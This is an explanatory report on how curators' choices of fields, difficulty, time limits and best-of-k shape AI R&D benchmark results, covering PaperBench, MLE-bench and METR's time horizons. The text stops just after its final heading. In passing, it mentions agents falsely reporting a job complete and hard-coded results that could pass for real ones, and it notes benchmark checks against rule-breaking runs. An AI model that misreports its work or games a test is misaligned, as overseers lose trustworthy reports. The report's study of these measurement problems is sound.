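# How the choice of fields, difficulty and time limits shapes AI R&amp;D benchmark results

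## What a task suite is and what its curators decide

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems. It includes preparing data, designing and training models, running experiments and deciding what to try next. An AI R&D task suite is a set of such jobs, with instructions and scoring rules, that researchers use to measure how much of this work an AI can do on its own. Researchers run the suite on agents. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it run code and use tools over many steps, so researchers can test the same model more than once with different software.

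People build these suites partly out of concern about safety. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), who built OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, warn that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the strongest models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than anyone can work out the consequences. They offer the suite as a capability measure for use in the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which tie each company's precautions to what its models can do. Other suites are meant simply to find out which agent is best at machine learning work.

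Somebody has to decide which tasks enter the suite and under what conditions agents and people attempt them. In this report, anyone who makes those decisions is a curator, and the main question is how far curators' decisions, rather than the contestants' abilities, determine who scores higher.

### One task from start to finish

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), short for "One Graphic Card - Seven Research Challenges", includes a simple example of a task. In the first of its seven challenges, the agent must train a small language model on about a million characters of Shakespeare to predict each next character as well as possible.

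The agent starts with a folder containing an instructions file, the text, a working training script, and a locked script that loads the data and computes the score. The training script builds a small four-layer network, passes over the text five times and reaches a starting score of 3.438 bits per byte. The score is the average number of bits needed to encode the next character using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Guessing evenly among the 65 different characters in the text would give a score of about six bits.

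The agent then has 40 minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. It may enlarge the network, lengthen the stretch of text the network processes at once, or replace the training method. It may not use the internet, install packages, load a model someone else has trained, or touch the scoring script. Every training run counts toward the 40 minutes, so the agent has to choose between trying another idea and training its best one for longer. When the time is up, a watchdog program stops the agent, and the scoring script runs outside the agent's folder on the saved models. Kampa and colleagues also check the logs and disqualify runs that broke the rules.

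The curators divide the improvement by the starting score to put different tasks on one scale. An agent that halved the starting score to 1.719 bits would earn 0.5 for the task.

Most suites also have a reference solution, a known good answer that shows what score is achievable. The Shakespeare task is weak in this respect because the published figures that Kampa and colleagues list for orientation come, as they warn, from set-ups that are not directly comparable. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, built each task around a reference solution. They took a recent paper, kept its data, its evaluation code and the older methods it had improved on, and removed the paper's own new method. The agent has to devise its own method, and its score is divided by the removed method's score, so 1.0 means parity. To check the set-up, they put the removed method back and found that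 it reproduced the paper's figures with small deviations.

One paper defines a task as a triple (R, T, g), where R is the starting code, T the written description and g the grader. Agents attempt each task under a budget B. In the paper's task on splitting materials-science text into units for a language model, B is 12 hours and $10 of paid model use.

Suites differ in the starting code they provide and in how they score the work. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents must reproduce the results of published papers and are given no starting code. A language model scores their work against a detailed marking scheme that the agents never see.

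### Why suites are small

Expert time is the first constraint. Each PaperBench marking scheme took several weeks to develop, with help from one of the paper's original authors, and the 20 schemes together contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items. Marking a single attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used an automated judge. Human reference attempts, the timed attempts by people that serve as the standard of comparison, took even more expert time. The team recruited eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning and collected three attempts at each of four papers.

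Measured human completion times are scarcest for long tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do autonomously, reported that its Time Horizon 1.1 suite had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of them and used estimates for the other 26.

Computing is the next cost. One pass through MLE-bench's 75 tasks, at up to 24 hours each, takes up to 1,800 hours on a GPU. One agent that Chan and colleagues tested also read 127.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and wrote 15 million per pass. A single pass is rarely enough, because the same agent can do well on one run and badly on the next. Starace and colleagues put the cost of one 12-hour attempt at a paper at about $400 for one of their agents, plus $66 for marking. Three attempts at all 20 papers would therefore cost roughly $28,000 for that agent.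 METR makes six runs per task, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a typical evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, because machines fail, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs.

Tasks closer to the work of a leading laboratory need even more computing. InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has only one task so far. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving each agent 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better method for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports an evaluation with two tasks, in which the agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. Sample tasks from OpenRSI, a project that turns open model-building efforts into tests, need between 5,815 and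 20,864 GPU-hours per run. The largest run takes more GPU-hours than eleven full passes through MLE-bench.

Garikaparthi and colleagues defend their five tasks as a choice of depth over breadth, and point to earlier suites with between two and seven. That is reasonable, but it makes the score depend heavily on each task. If tasks count equally, replacing one of the five replaces a fifth of the score, compared with a seventy-fifth in MLE-bench.

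Tasks with equal weights can also have unequal effects on the average. In 1GC-7RC, the starting script for image classification gets 34.3% of images right, so a perfect agent could improve on it by 192%. The starting script for predicting forest types from tables of measurements is already right 80.6% of the time, so a perfect agent could improve on it by only 24%. Each task counts for one seventh of the average, but the image task can raise it about eight times as much.

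### Field mix, difficulty filter and time budget

The field mix is the share of a suite's tasks, or of its score, that comes from each research field or kind of work. Epoch AI's first attempt at listing the work of a leading AI company has more than sixty tasks in six categories, so a suite of five or twenty tasks can only be a sample. MLE-bench takes its tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Its curators acknowledge that Kaggle problems come with a clear statement, clean data and a fixed measure of success, which real AI research often lacks. InnovatorBench, as *Interaction as Intelligence Part II* (2025) describes it, has 20 tasks from 14 papers, all on research into large language models, including how to construct training data and design rewards. Although both suites test machine learning research in some sense, an agent that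 does well on one will not necessarily do well on the other.

The difficulty filter is a rule that keeps or drops candidate tasks according to how hard they are for people or for models. Curators need one because every suite has a ceiling, where nearly all contestants succeed, and a floor, where nearly all fail, and scores in either region don't separate the contestants. Difficulty can mean several things. MLE-bench estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need, while a curator who drops whatever current models already solve is measuring difficulty by the contestants' own results.

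The time budget is how long a person or an agent may spend on a task. Curators set one limit for agents and another for people, and the two seldom match. Agents in MLE-bench have 24 hours of wall-clock time for contests in which the human entrants often had weeks or months. In PaperBench's main experiment, agents had at most 12 hours, a limit that Starace and colleagues chose for practical reasons. Their human participants worked part-time over up to four weeks, and after the first week only the best of the three people on each paper continued.

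That last detail is an example of best-of-k, which means making k separate attempts and keeping the one that scores best. It belongs with the time budget because three 12-hour attempts take as much effort as one 36-hour attempt. Comparing the best of three people with an agent's average run favours the people, even if every attempt has the same time limit.

Six suites that recur in later sections show how differently curators have decided.

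| Suite | Tasks | Fields | Source of tasks | Limit for agents | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues | 75 | 15 problem types, including text, images and signals | Kaggle competitions | 24 hours wall-clock | Medal thresholds from each contest's leaderboard |
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | 20 | 12 machine learning topics | Papers from a 2024 conference (ICML) | 12 hours wall-clock in the main experiment | Three attempts at each of 4 papers |
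| Time Horizon 1.1, METR | 228 | Mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity | Two existing suites (RE-Bench and HCAST) and a set of short software tasks | A cap on tokens and on time | Experts' working times, measured or estimated |
| ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues | 5, with 39 sub-tasks | Continual learning, reinforcement learning, text splitting, image-text search, explaining time-series models | Papers from 2025 conferences | 12 to 24 hours wall-clock | Score of the paper's removed method |
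| 1GC-7RC, Kampa and colleagues | 7 | 6 machine learning subfields | Standard public datasets | 40 to 120 minutes wall-clock | None timed; published figures for orientation |
| InnovationEval, Owen and Bye | 1 | Post-training of language models | One recent paper | 3,000 GPU-hours | Improvement achieved in that paper |

Time Horizon 1.1 differs from the other entries in the last column because it uses people to measure how long each task is. METR reports the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

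### What an hour means

The limits in the table are in different units and can rarely be converted from one to another. Wall-clock time runs from start to stop, including time spent waiting for a model to train. Active human work is the time a person spends working on the task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active time to make a training script run faster with an AI's help. PaperBench's timesheets also include hours in which a participant's machine ran experiments unattended. Someone who works for six hours and leaves a job running for another ten overnight has done six hours of active work, but sixteen hours by PaperBench's count.

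GPU-hours are the number of processors multiplied by the hours each one runs. The 3,000 GPU-hours in InnovationEval would last 125 days on one processor and just under 16 days on eight. Processors also differ in memory. MLE-bench's agents had an A10 with 24 gigabytes, much less memory than the A100 in the Shakespeare task has. Tokens measure how much the model reads and writes. A dollar budget can cover anything that has a price, but prices change, so an old budget may buy far more today.

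Suites often combine several limits. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, defines a budget as a list of separate caps on resources such as wall-clock time, computing and storage, all of which an agent must stay within. Some caps are easy to miss. The most successful agent software in the original MLE-bench tests stopped after 24 hours or 500 candidate solutions, whichever came first, so a fast model could reach the candidate limit hours before the time limit. Secondary reports can also state the same suite's limit differently. For RE-Bench, a suite of seven research engineering tasks, Kampa and colleagues give a limit of eight hours of compute, while Garikaparthi and colleagues give 8 to 32 hours.

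### AI against people, and one model against another

Readers use a suite to judge whether AI is ahead of human experts and whether one model is better than another. A reversal is a change in who leads when a curator's choice changes and the contestants stay the same. A choice can reverse one of these conclusions without changing the other.

Suppose, for example, that agent A scores 40 and agent B scores 30, while human experts average 25 after two hours of work and 55 after twenty. A curator who gives the experts two hours will report that both agents beat them, while one who gives them twenty will report that the experts beat both agents. Agent A is ahead of agent B in both reports because the agents' attempts are the same.

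The mix of fields can change which agent leads, even when people outscore both. Suppose agent A scores 60 on vision tasks and 20 on language tasks, agent B scores 30 and 40, and people score 80 on both. If the suite is split equally between the two fields, A leads B by 40 to 35. If language tasks make up three quarters of the suite, B leads A by 37.5 to 30. People average 80 under either mix. A longer time limit for the agents could change both results, since it may raise one agent's score more than the other's and may also let one of them outscore people.

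The ranking of models and the comparison between models and people may rest on different tasks. Starace and colleagues compared models on all 20 papers but had human attempts on only four. Replacing any of the other 16 could change which model leads but would not affect the comparison with people.

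## Four views of what a suite should contain

Curators choose different fields, difficulty levels and time limits largely because they want to find out different things. Starace and colleagues wanted to know how an agent compares with a person on the same job. METR wanted a measure that would track progress over many years. OpenAI and some of METR's critics look at the work people do in their jobs, while ResearchGym and InnovationEval test whether an agent can take a research project from idea to result.

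### The same task and the same clock

The most direct way to compare AI with human experts is to give both the same task under the same conditions and grade their work the same way. PaperBench's human study comes close to this. Starace and colleagues gave participants the same papers and author clarifications as the agents, with instructions as close as possible to the agents'. Neither group could consult the original authors' code. Both used a single A10 GPU, though four human attempts used a faster A100 because A10s were unavailable. The team reran every submission on a fresh machine before grading it, so that hard-coded results could not pass for real ones.

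Comparing an agent with human participants on the same papers requires no theory of what makes a task hard, because a badly explained paper makes the task harder for both. The comparison can also show how each progresses over time. The team ran one agent for 36 hours and graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. It also graded copies of the participants' work according to the hours they had logged.

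Starace and colleagues think the tasks should be large enough that nobody finishes early, and they expected each paper to take an expert at least several days to replicate. Their marking schemes give credit for correct code and completed runs as well as for matching results, so unfinished work still earns a score. In RE-Bench, by contrast, most tasks come with a function that the agent can run to see its score. Starace and colleagues wanted to test whether an agent can carry out and connect many kinds of research work, and they think no such function can measure that. They drew their fields from papers that a leading conference had singled out, because they considered many Kaggle competitions dated and relatively simple.

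PaperBench concedes that 20 papers are few, but points out that its marking schemes contain thousands of separate requirements. Those requirements do less to widen the range of fields, since hundreds of them from one reinforcement learning paper still test one reinforcement learning project. PaperBench also concedes that its automated judge is less accurate than an expert. The original code for almost all the papers is online, and a future model may have memorised it in training, which would give it an advantage even if humans and AI had the same number of hours. The human participants had advantages too, because they worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The study therefore compares AI working alone with experts who may have had help from AI.

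### Human working time as the yardstick

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR set out to measure AI progress since 2019. A comparison on four papers cannot show this, because no model in 2019 could have begun such a task. David Rein, a co-author, explained in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that most benchmarks cover one domain or a narrow range of difficulty. Models do badly at first, then reach the ceiling, and researchers move on to something harder. As a result, he said, anyone who wants to describe progress over several years has to compare unlike tests by intuition.

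Human working time gives these tests a common unit. A skilled person needs a few seconds to pick out the file most likely to contain a password, and a few minutes to write a short script that processes a small table of data. One RE-Bench task, repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its internal representations of words, takes about eight hours to do reasonably well. METR can therefore give its result for each AI in hours of human work, which people who have never seen the tasks can understand.

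Rein also wants the measure to capture something that harder exam questions don't test. By 2025 models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. METR therefore tries to exclude expertise from the measure by timing people who already have the relevant skills. The measure then roughly reflects the number of steps a task requires, which Rein thinks is closer to agency, though he calls this an open area. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation might each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, although the equation is harder in an obvious sense. Rein replied that METR intends to exclude that kind of difficulty.

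METR counts only people's successful attempts, for a similar reason. A success proves that someone can do the task in that time, but a failure may mean only that METR chose someone who had never used the necessary tool, that the equipment broke, or that the participant got bored.

This approach needs tasks of very different lengths, because a suite of only eight-hour tasks could not measure a weak model's ability. It does not need equal time limits, because it measures task length in human hours and does not count the agent's own hours. METR concentrates on software, machine learning and cybersecurity partly because it worries most about AI that speeds up AI research, and partly because a program can check the answers. Rein accepts that AI developers also concentrate on these fields, so the results may overstate what models can do elsewhere. He also concedes that a task's messiness matters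 as well as its length, and that timing people on tasks of weeks or months would become very expensive.

### METR's own account of the limits

In January 2026 METR published a note in which one of the paper's main authors explained how people misread the measure. A four-hour time horizon means that an AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take people four hours, not that it can work alone for four hours. It usually finishes such tasks much sooner than people do. A manager also cannot safely hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

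The estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more precise because the models' performance is correlated, but the author sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

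Estimating horizons at very high success rates requires far better suites. For a 99% horizon, METR would want about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's calculated 99% horizon would be zero.

The choice of field makes a much larger difference. According to the note, horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. The author acknowledges that METR's choice of difficulty could also bias the results, since METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. Automatic scoring is another problem, because developers can train models on any task a program can score. To avoid overstating real ability, METR would have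 to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies build for training.

Choices about how to time humans can change a model's time horizon by more than a quarter. METR's participants were skilled professionals, but the best engineers at AI companies would be faster. Counting failed attempts would make the tasks look longer, as would using the ordinary mean instead of METR's geometric mean. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half.

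It is unclear what very long horizons mean, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take people months involve working with others. In the note's example, an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. The suite has no tasks that would distinguish between these two cases.

The author still stands by the long-run trend, a doubling of the time horizon every six or seven months. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so moderate errors in the human times hardly affect the slope. If every human time were ten times too long, each model's horizon would fall to a tenth. With a doubling every seven months, models would then reach any given horizon about 23 months later than the chart suggests, but the doubling time would stay the same. This argument is weaker if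 the errors are concentrated in the long tasks. The author relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of these have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Even a sound trend is little help in judging which of two recent models is better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

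### Tasks from researchers' own work

Other critics think the tasks are the main weakness. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, starts from five differences that METR had listed between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. There are no other agents to work with or compete against. Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource, very few penalize a single mistake, and the surroundings seldom change unless the agent changes them. Rein mentioned a colleague who would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because they come with instructions, while in real work much of the challenge is deciding what to do.

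In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain why this keeps happening. Curators set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones and prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) uses the word "streetlighting" for extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. Fine-tuning a small language model is much easier to measure than coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and with no clear criterion for success, and results on the first may be of little use for forecasting the second.

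One view is that a suite should contain tasks from people's jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the requests that the company's researchers make to coding agents. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The researchers' requests determine the mix of fields, and no curator has to set difficulty or time limits in advance. Hong and colleagues collected tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the AI's work by the standards they expect of people. The agent has to gather context and use tools as an employee would.

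OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It can score a task only when it can find out what happened, so it leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes. This brings back part of the original problem, because critics say benchmarks lack work with no clear outcome. OpenAI also warns that simple counts, such as the amount of code written, are hard to interpret. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they handle worst take up more of the researchers' time and increasingly determine how fast research can go. In November 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which also covers how researchers divide their time and what they think of using AI.

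Records of this kind have two further weaknesses as a basis for comparison. Researchers choose what to delegate, so the success rate may rise because the agents have improved or because people have learned what to ask for. Also, nobody does the same tasks by hand or gives every model the same set, so researchers cannot tell directly from the records whether AI is ahead of people or which model is best. Hong and colleagues avoid the last problem by using a fixed collection of tasks, which takes more work than most benchmarks require.

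Witkin goes further than the other critics and argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's chart. His points about realism don't establish that, since a test made of tidy tasks can still show progress on tidy tasks. A reader commented on the article that the chart clearly contains some information, and that critics should predict where its trend will fail so that others can check.

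### Whole research projects

A task taken from real research may cover only a small part of it. A researcher who asks an agent to fix a training run has already decided what to train. Owen and Bye accept that AI can write research software, create datasets and improve a defined score, but they name complete research projects as an obvious gap in the evidence. Garikaparthi and colleagues similarly complain that in some earlier suites agents propose ideas that nobody then tests, while in others they do engineering or reproduce known work, with little room for new ideas. They describe research as a loop of proposing a hypothesis, testing it and changing course in response to the result.

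An agent could be good at every part of that loop and still rarely complete it. If a project had ten independent steps and the agent got each one right 90% of the time, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time. In a complete project, the agent must also decide when to abandon an idea, which a test of one step doesn't require.

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes existing suites for testing narrow skills in simplified settings. In slides for the same conference, Wu adds that these suites often treat reproducing a known result as success, which makes it difficult to evaluate a new method. This criticism applies directly to PaperBench, where an agent earns a perfect score by reproducing what someone else discovered.

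To build ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers from 2025 conferences. They had a language model extract facts about each paper and checked 100 of the results by hand. They then filtered out surveys, theoretical work, papers without public code or data, and experiments that needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. They chose five of the remaining 90 papers by hand, looking for objective scoring, room for new algorithms, realistic running times and a spread of fields.

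Those who favour whole projects disagree about how much computing power to allow. Garikaparthi and colleagues wanted tasks that run on one GPU within about 24 hours, because few outsiders can repeat a test that needs a cluster. Wu objects that limited resources rule out long, large-scale experiments, and Owen and Bye gave their agents far more computing power. Giving each run more computing power allows experiments closer to those of a leading laboratory but leaves room for fewer repeated runs.

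Garikaparthi and colleagues concede that reliable grading is the main obstacle to adding tasks. A new paper can also soon enter models' training data. Models released before Owen and Bye finished their report had probably seen the paper in training, so they no longer had to invent anything. A published method is also a flawed human standard, because it shows how well its inventors did but not how long they took, and it is a selected success. ResearchGym's papers earned distinctions at leading conferences, while failed projects left no paper to compare with. Using these papers as the standard is much like comparing an agent with the best of many human attempts.

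### Where the views part

PaperBench treats equal hours as a fair basis for comparing people and agents, but agents write code much faster and their hours cost less. Rein estimated in 2025 that an agent's attempt at one of METR's longer tasks cost at most a tenth of what a qualified person would be paid to do it. With equal money, an agent could therefore make at least ten attempts for each human one. Giving both the same amount of computing would change the comparison again, because a training run takes just as long whether a person or an agent starts it.

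METR's method also assumes that the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty for AI, and OpenAI assumes the same when it groups its researchers' tasks. But METR's note reports that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs. The note says the reason is unclear. Rein argues against measuring difficulty by what people charge, because multiplying ten-digit numbers was expensive when people did it by hand, yet machines soon did it easily. His example counts equally against measuring difficulty by how long people take. Witkin doubts METR's times because METR paid participants by the hour and often gave them unfamiliar work. If the times are too long, AI looks closer to human experts than it is.

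All the curators filter their tasks. OpenAI, for example, drops sessions with uncertain outcomes. They disagree over whether a filter can treat people and models alike. Removing every task that current models can solve leaves only the models' failures but keeps many tasks that people can solve. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, but does not rule out a bias. Even a filter based only on cost or ease of scoring can favour whichever group is better at short, well-defined work.

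The remaining disagreement is over how well the included work represents the rest. Filan suggested to Rein that if AI needed five abilities to improve itself, there would be a huge difference between having four and having all five, and asked whether METR's tasks cover everything that matters. Rein thought the concern was legitimate, but hoped that a varied suite covers enough skills for its results to carry over to work METR has not measured. He thought a proper check would be to hold back tasks that differ systematically from the others and see whether results on the main suite predict results on them. METR had not done this when he spoke. The same doubt applies to using five complete projects, since success in reinforcement learning may not carry over to language models. OpenAI's records come from real research, but they cover only the work that researchers chose to hand over.

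## How the time limit decides whether agents or human experts win

In PaperBench's human study, the agent outscored the researchers in the first hours, but after 48 hours the researchers had scored 41.4% and the agent 26.6%. Starace and colleagues could see this change because they graded both sides at several points. They concluded that models did not yet outperform people. If they had stopped everyone after six hours, they would have reported that an AI agent outscored human experts.

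The study dates from April 2025, and its agent ran on o1, a model OpenAI released in December 2024. The agent's scores are much too old to describe current AI, but the study still shows how changing the time limit can reverse whether agents or human experts win, and researchers still use its human result as a standard.

### PaperBench's human study

The eight participants came from universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, and all had passed a CV screen and a technical test. They made 12 attempts at four papers, with some people trying more than one. One of the papers, *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, describes a way to adjust a trained model to unfamiliar data with little computation. The human attempt at that paper ended after 24 hours, so the 48-hour scores cover only the other three. Only the best person on each paper continued after the first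 week, so the 41.4% comes from just three attempts.

For the long run with o1, Starace and colleagues used agent software that kept the model from finishing early and prompted it to work in small steps, and they repeated the run three times. o1 earned most of its score in the first hour and barely improved after that. The human experts started slowly and moved ahead after 24 hours. The team graded o1's work at 12 and 36 hours but not in between, which matters little because its score was almost flat. Over all 20 papers, o1 averaged 24.4% with a 12-hour limit and 26.0% with a 36-hour limit.

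On the three papers in the human comparison, o1 scored 26.6%, close to its average of 26.0% over 20 papers, so those three were probably not unusually hard for it.

It is easy to compare mismatched scores from this study. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 21% for the best reported agent with 41% for people. The 21% is the average over 20 papers, with a 12-hour limit, for an agent running on a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 41% is for 48 hours on three papers, and counts only the best of three people on each paper. On the same three papers, the gap between people and o1 was about 15 points rather than 20.

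Starace and colleagues report that this reversal on PaperBench matches the earlier, 2024 results from RE-Bench, where agents also led at first but fell behind people when both had more time.

### Why the agent started fast and levelled off

Human scores rose slowly at first, and Starace and colleagues suggest this was because people had to read an unfamiliar paper before writing anything useful. o1 could read the paper and write a lot of code within an hour. It scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of the suite that grades only the code, compared with 24.4% on the full version. PaperBench's partial credit for code therefore gave o1 early points for the part of the job it did best. If PaperBench had counted only results that matched the paper's, o1's early lead would probably have been smaller and people might have overtaken it sooner.

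In the later hours, the work changes to running the experiments, noticing that a number is wrong, working out why and deciding which repair to try first. The agents did little of this. The team allowed up to 12 hours to rerun each submission's experiments from a clean start, but the scripts that agents wrote finished in five and a half minutes on average. In the logs, no agent planned well for the time it had. Most of the models often stopped early, either after reporting that the job was complete or after meeting a problem they could not solve.

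Some of this was due to the software around the model. With the team's simpler software, which let the model stop at any time, o1 averaged only 13.2% under the same 12-hour limit. Removing that option and changing the prompts nearly doubled its score. A curve that levels off after an hour therefore depends on both the model and its software, and a better set-up may keep it rising.

Chen and colleagues built such a set-up, called AiScientist, and tried to find out what stops agents from improving in the later hours. They argue that research has to build on earlier work, but a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. A single agent has to fit a growing history of code, logs and failed experiments into the limited text it can read at once. Agents that share the work usually pass each other short summaries, which may leave out details needed to find a fault hours later. In AiScientist,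 a coordinating agent gives jobs to specialists, and all of them record their plans, results and diagnoses in shared files that later agents can open.

To test the explanation, they removed the shared files and left the rest of the system in place. The PaperBench score fell by 6.4 points, and the share of attempts that earned a medal on a subset of MLE-bench's contests fell by 31.8 points. The loss came mostly from later rounds of improvement and less from producing a first working version. This is good evidence that poor record-keeping causes part of the levelling-off.

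In one of their runs, an agent working on detecting insulting comments was also still improving after many hours. It went through 74 rounds of experiments in 23 hours and set a new best score 18 times. Its score on the validation data, which it used to check its progress, rose from 0.903 to 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 means the model ranks every insulting comment above every harmless one. The final score is probably slightly too high, because choosing among 74 versions using the same data favours some that did well by luck. This is also a single run on one well-defined contest, chosen as an illustration. Still, it is a reason not to assume that all agents plateau as early as o1 did.

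### Best-of-k

A long time limit can be divided into many short attempts. If an agent makes little progress after its first hour, an operator with 32 hours can run it 32 times for an hour each and submit the best result. This method, called best-of-k, can raise the agent's score even if no single run improves with more time.

An invented example shows how much it helps. Suppose that a one-hour run has a 10% chance of finding a good solution, which scores 1.0, and otherwise produces a poor one, which scores 0.3. If the runs are independent, the chance that all k of them are poor is 0.9^k. The expected score of the best run is then

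1.0 × (1 − 0.9^k) + 0.3 × 0.9^k = 1 − 0.7 × 0.9^k.

A single run has an expected score of 0.37. Suppose a person working on the same task scores 0.10 after two hours, 0.75 after eight and 1.20 after 32.

| Hours for each side | Agent, best run chosen correctly | Agent, run chosen by a faulty test | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.20 |

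The agent wins easily at two hours, and the human expert wins at eight and 32 hours. The time limit is the only condition that changes between the rows.

These figures assume that the operator can recognise the best run. An operator who has no way to score the runs and submits one at random has an expected score of 0.37, however many runs there are. The faulty test in the table passes every good run but also one poor run in ten, and the operator picks at random from those that pass. The test's errors matter more as the number of runs grows. At two hours they hardly matter, because there are only two runs to choose from. At 32 hours they lower the expected score from 0.98 to 0.67, because nearly half of the runs that pass are poor.

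Best-of-k is therefore much easier to use in some suites than in others. Most RE-Bench tasks let the agent see its score, so choosing between attempts is simple. PaperBench hides its marking scheme, so an agent with 32 finished attempts would have to guess which was best. An operator could have the automated judge mark all 32 for about $2,100, or $66 each. When Starace and colleagues compared that judge with human markers, it was right on 83% of individual items. Mistakes on hundreds of items partly cancel out, but if the judge consistently overscores some kind of bad work, keeping the highest-scoring attempt will tend to select that work.

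Best-of-k also has a ceiling, which is 1.0 in the example because no one-hour run scores higher. The person passes 1.0 by building on earlier work. To match the person at 32 hours, the agent would have to do the same in longer runs, as AiScientist did in the insult task. Operators can mix the two approaches, for instance by making four eight-hour runs, and the best division depends on how quickly a single run stops improving.

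The formula also gives too high an estimate because runs are not fully independent. The same model often makes the same mistake each time it attempts the same problem. Suppose it always succeeds on one task in ten and always fails on the other nine. Its average for a single run is still 0.37, but repeating the runs does not raise its score. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so a curator has to measure a best-of-32 score rather than calculate it from the average of single runs.

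### Equal money and parallel runs

Comparing people and agents over the same number of hours ignores the lower price of an agent's time. Tom Cunningham's July 2026 survey in METR's *Notes* covers ways to compare agents as spending increases and against human performance.

Prices can greatly change the result. Suppose, in the invented example, that an hour of the agent's work costs a tenth as much as an hour of the person's. The money for two human hours then buys 20 runs, with an expected best score of 0.91. The money for eight human hours buys 80 runs, with an expected best score of almost 1.00, so the agent now beats the person's 0.75. At 32 hours the person still leads by 1.20 to 1.00. If the person's score rises steadily between the times in the table, the person overtakes the agent after a little more than seven hours when they have equal time, and after about 21 hours when they have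 equal money.

In this case, accounting for cost moves the crossing but does not remove it, because an agent's score cannot exceed the best that one run can reach, however many cheap runs it gets. The crossing would disappear if the person's score levelled off below 1.0. Whether cost matters therefore depends on where the human curve levels off, which takes longest to measure.

The cost advantage was also much smaller for o1 than it is for later systems. A 12-hour attempt with o1 cost about $400, or $33 an hour, which is not far from an ordinary wage. A year later, Chen and colleagues reported that AiScientist, running on GLM-5 with a 24-hour limit, cost an average of $12.20 per paper, so the price of one o1 attempt would have covered 32 papers. A comparison at equal cost can therefore go out of date as prices fall.

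Agents can also run in parallel. With enough processors, all 32 one-hour runs would finish within an hour, with an expected best score of 0.98, when the person had barely started. The agent would have used one hour of wall-clock time and 32 hours of computing time. Wall-clock time is the relevant measure of how fast AI could speed up research, as long as there are enough processors for everyone's runs. At a company where researchers already compete for processors, 32 parallel runs take computing time away from other experiments.

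People who use agents can also work on several tasks at once. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes software developers who do this, and explains that it complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. If a developer moves between three tasks and finishes them all after six hours, one could count either two hours or six for each task.

Giving agents and human experts equal hours is still a sensible way to measure how well each turns more time into better work, but it is a poor way to decide whom to hire. A curator who reports results under only one time limit leaves readers to guess which purpose those results suit.

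### Whose hours make up the human curve

The human side of the comparison is also the product of choices, and in PaperBench those choices pull in different directions.

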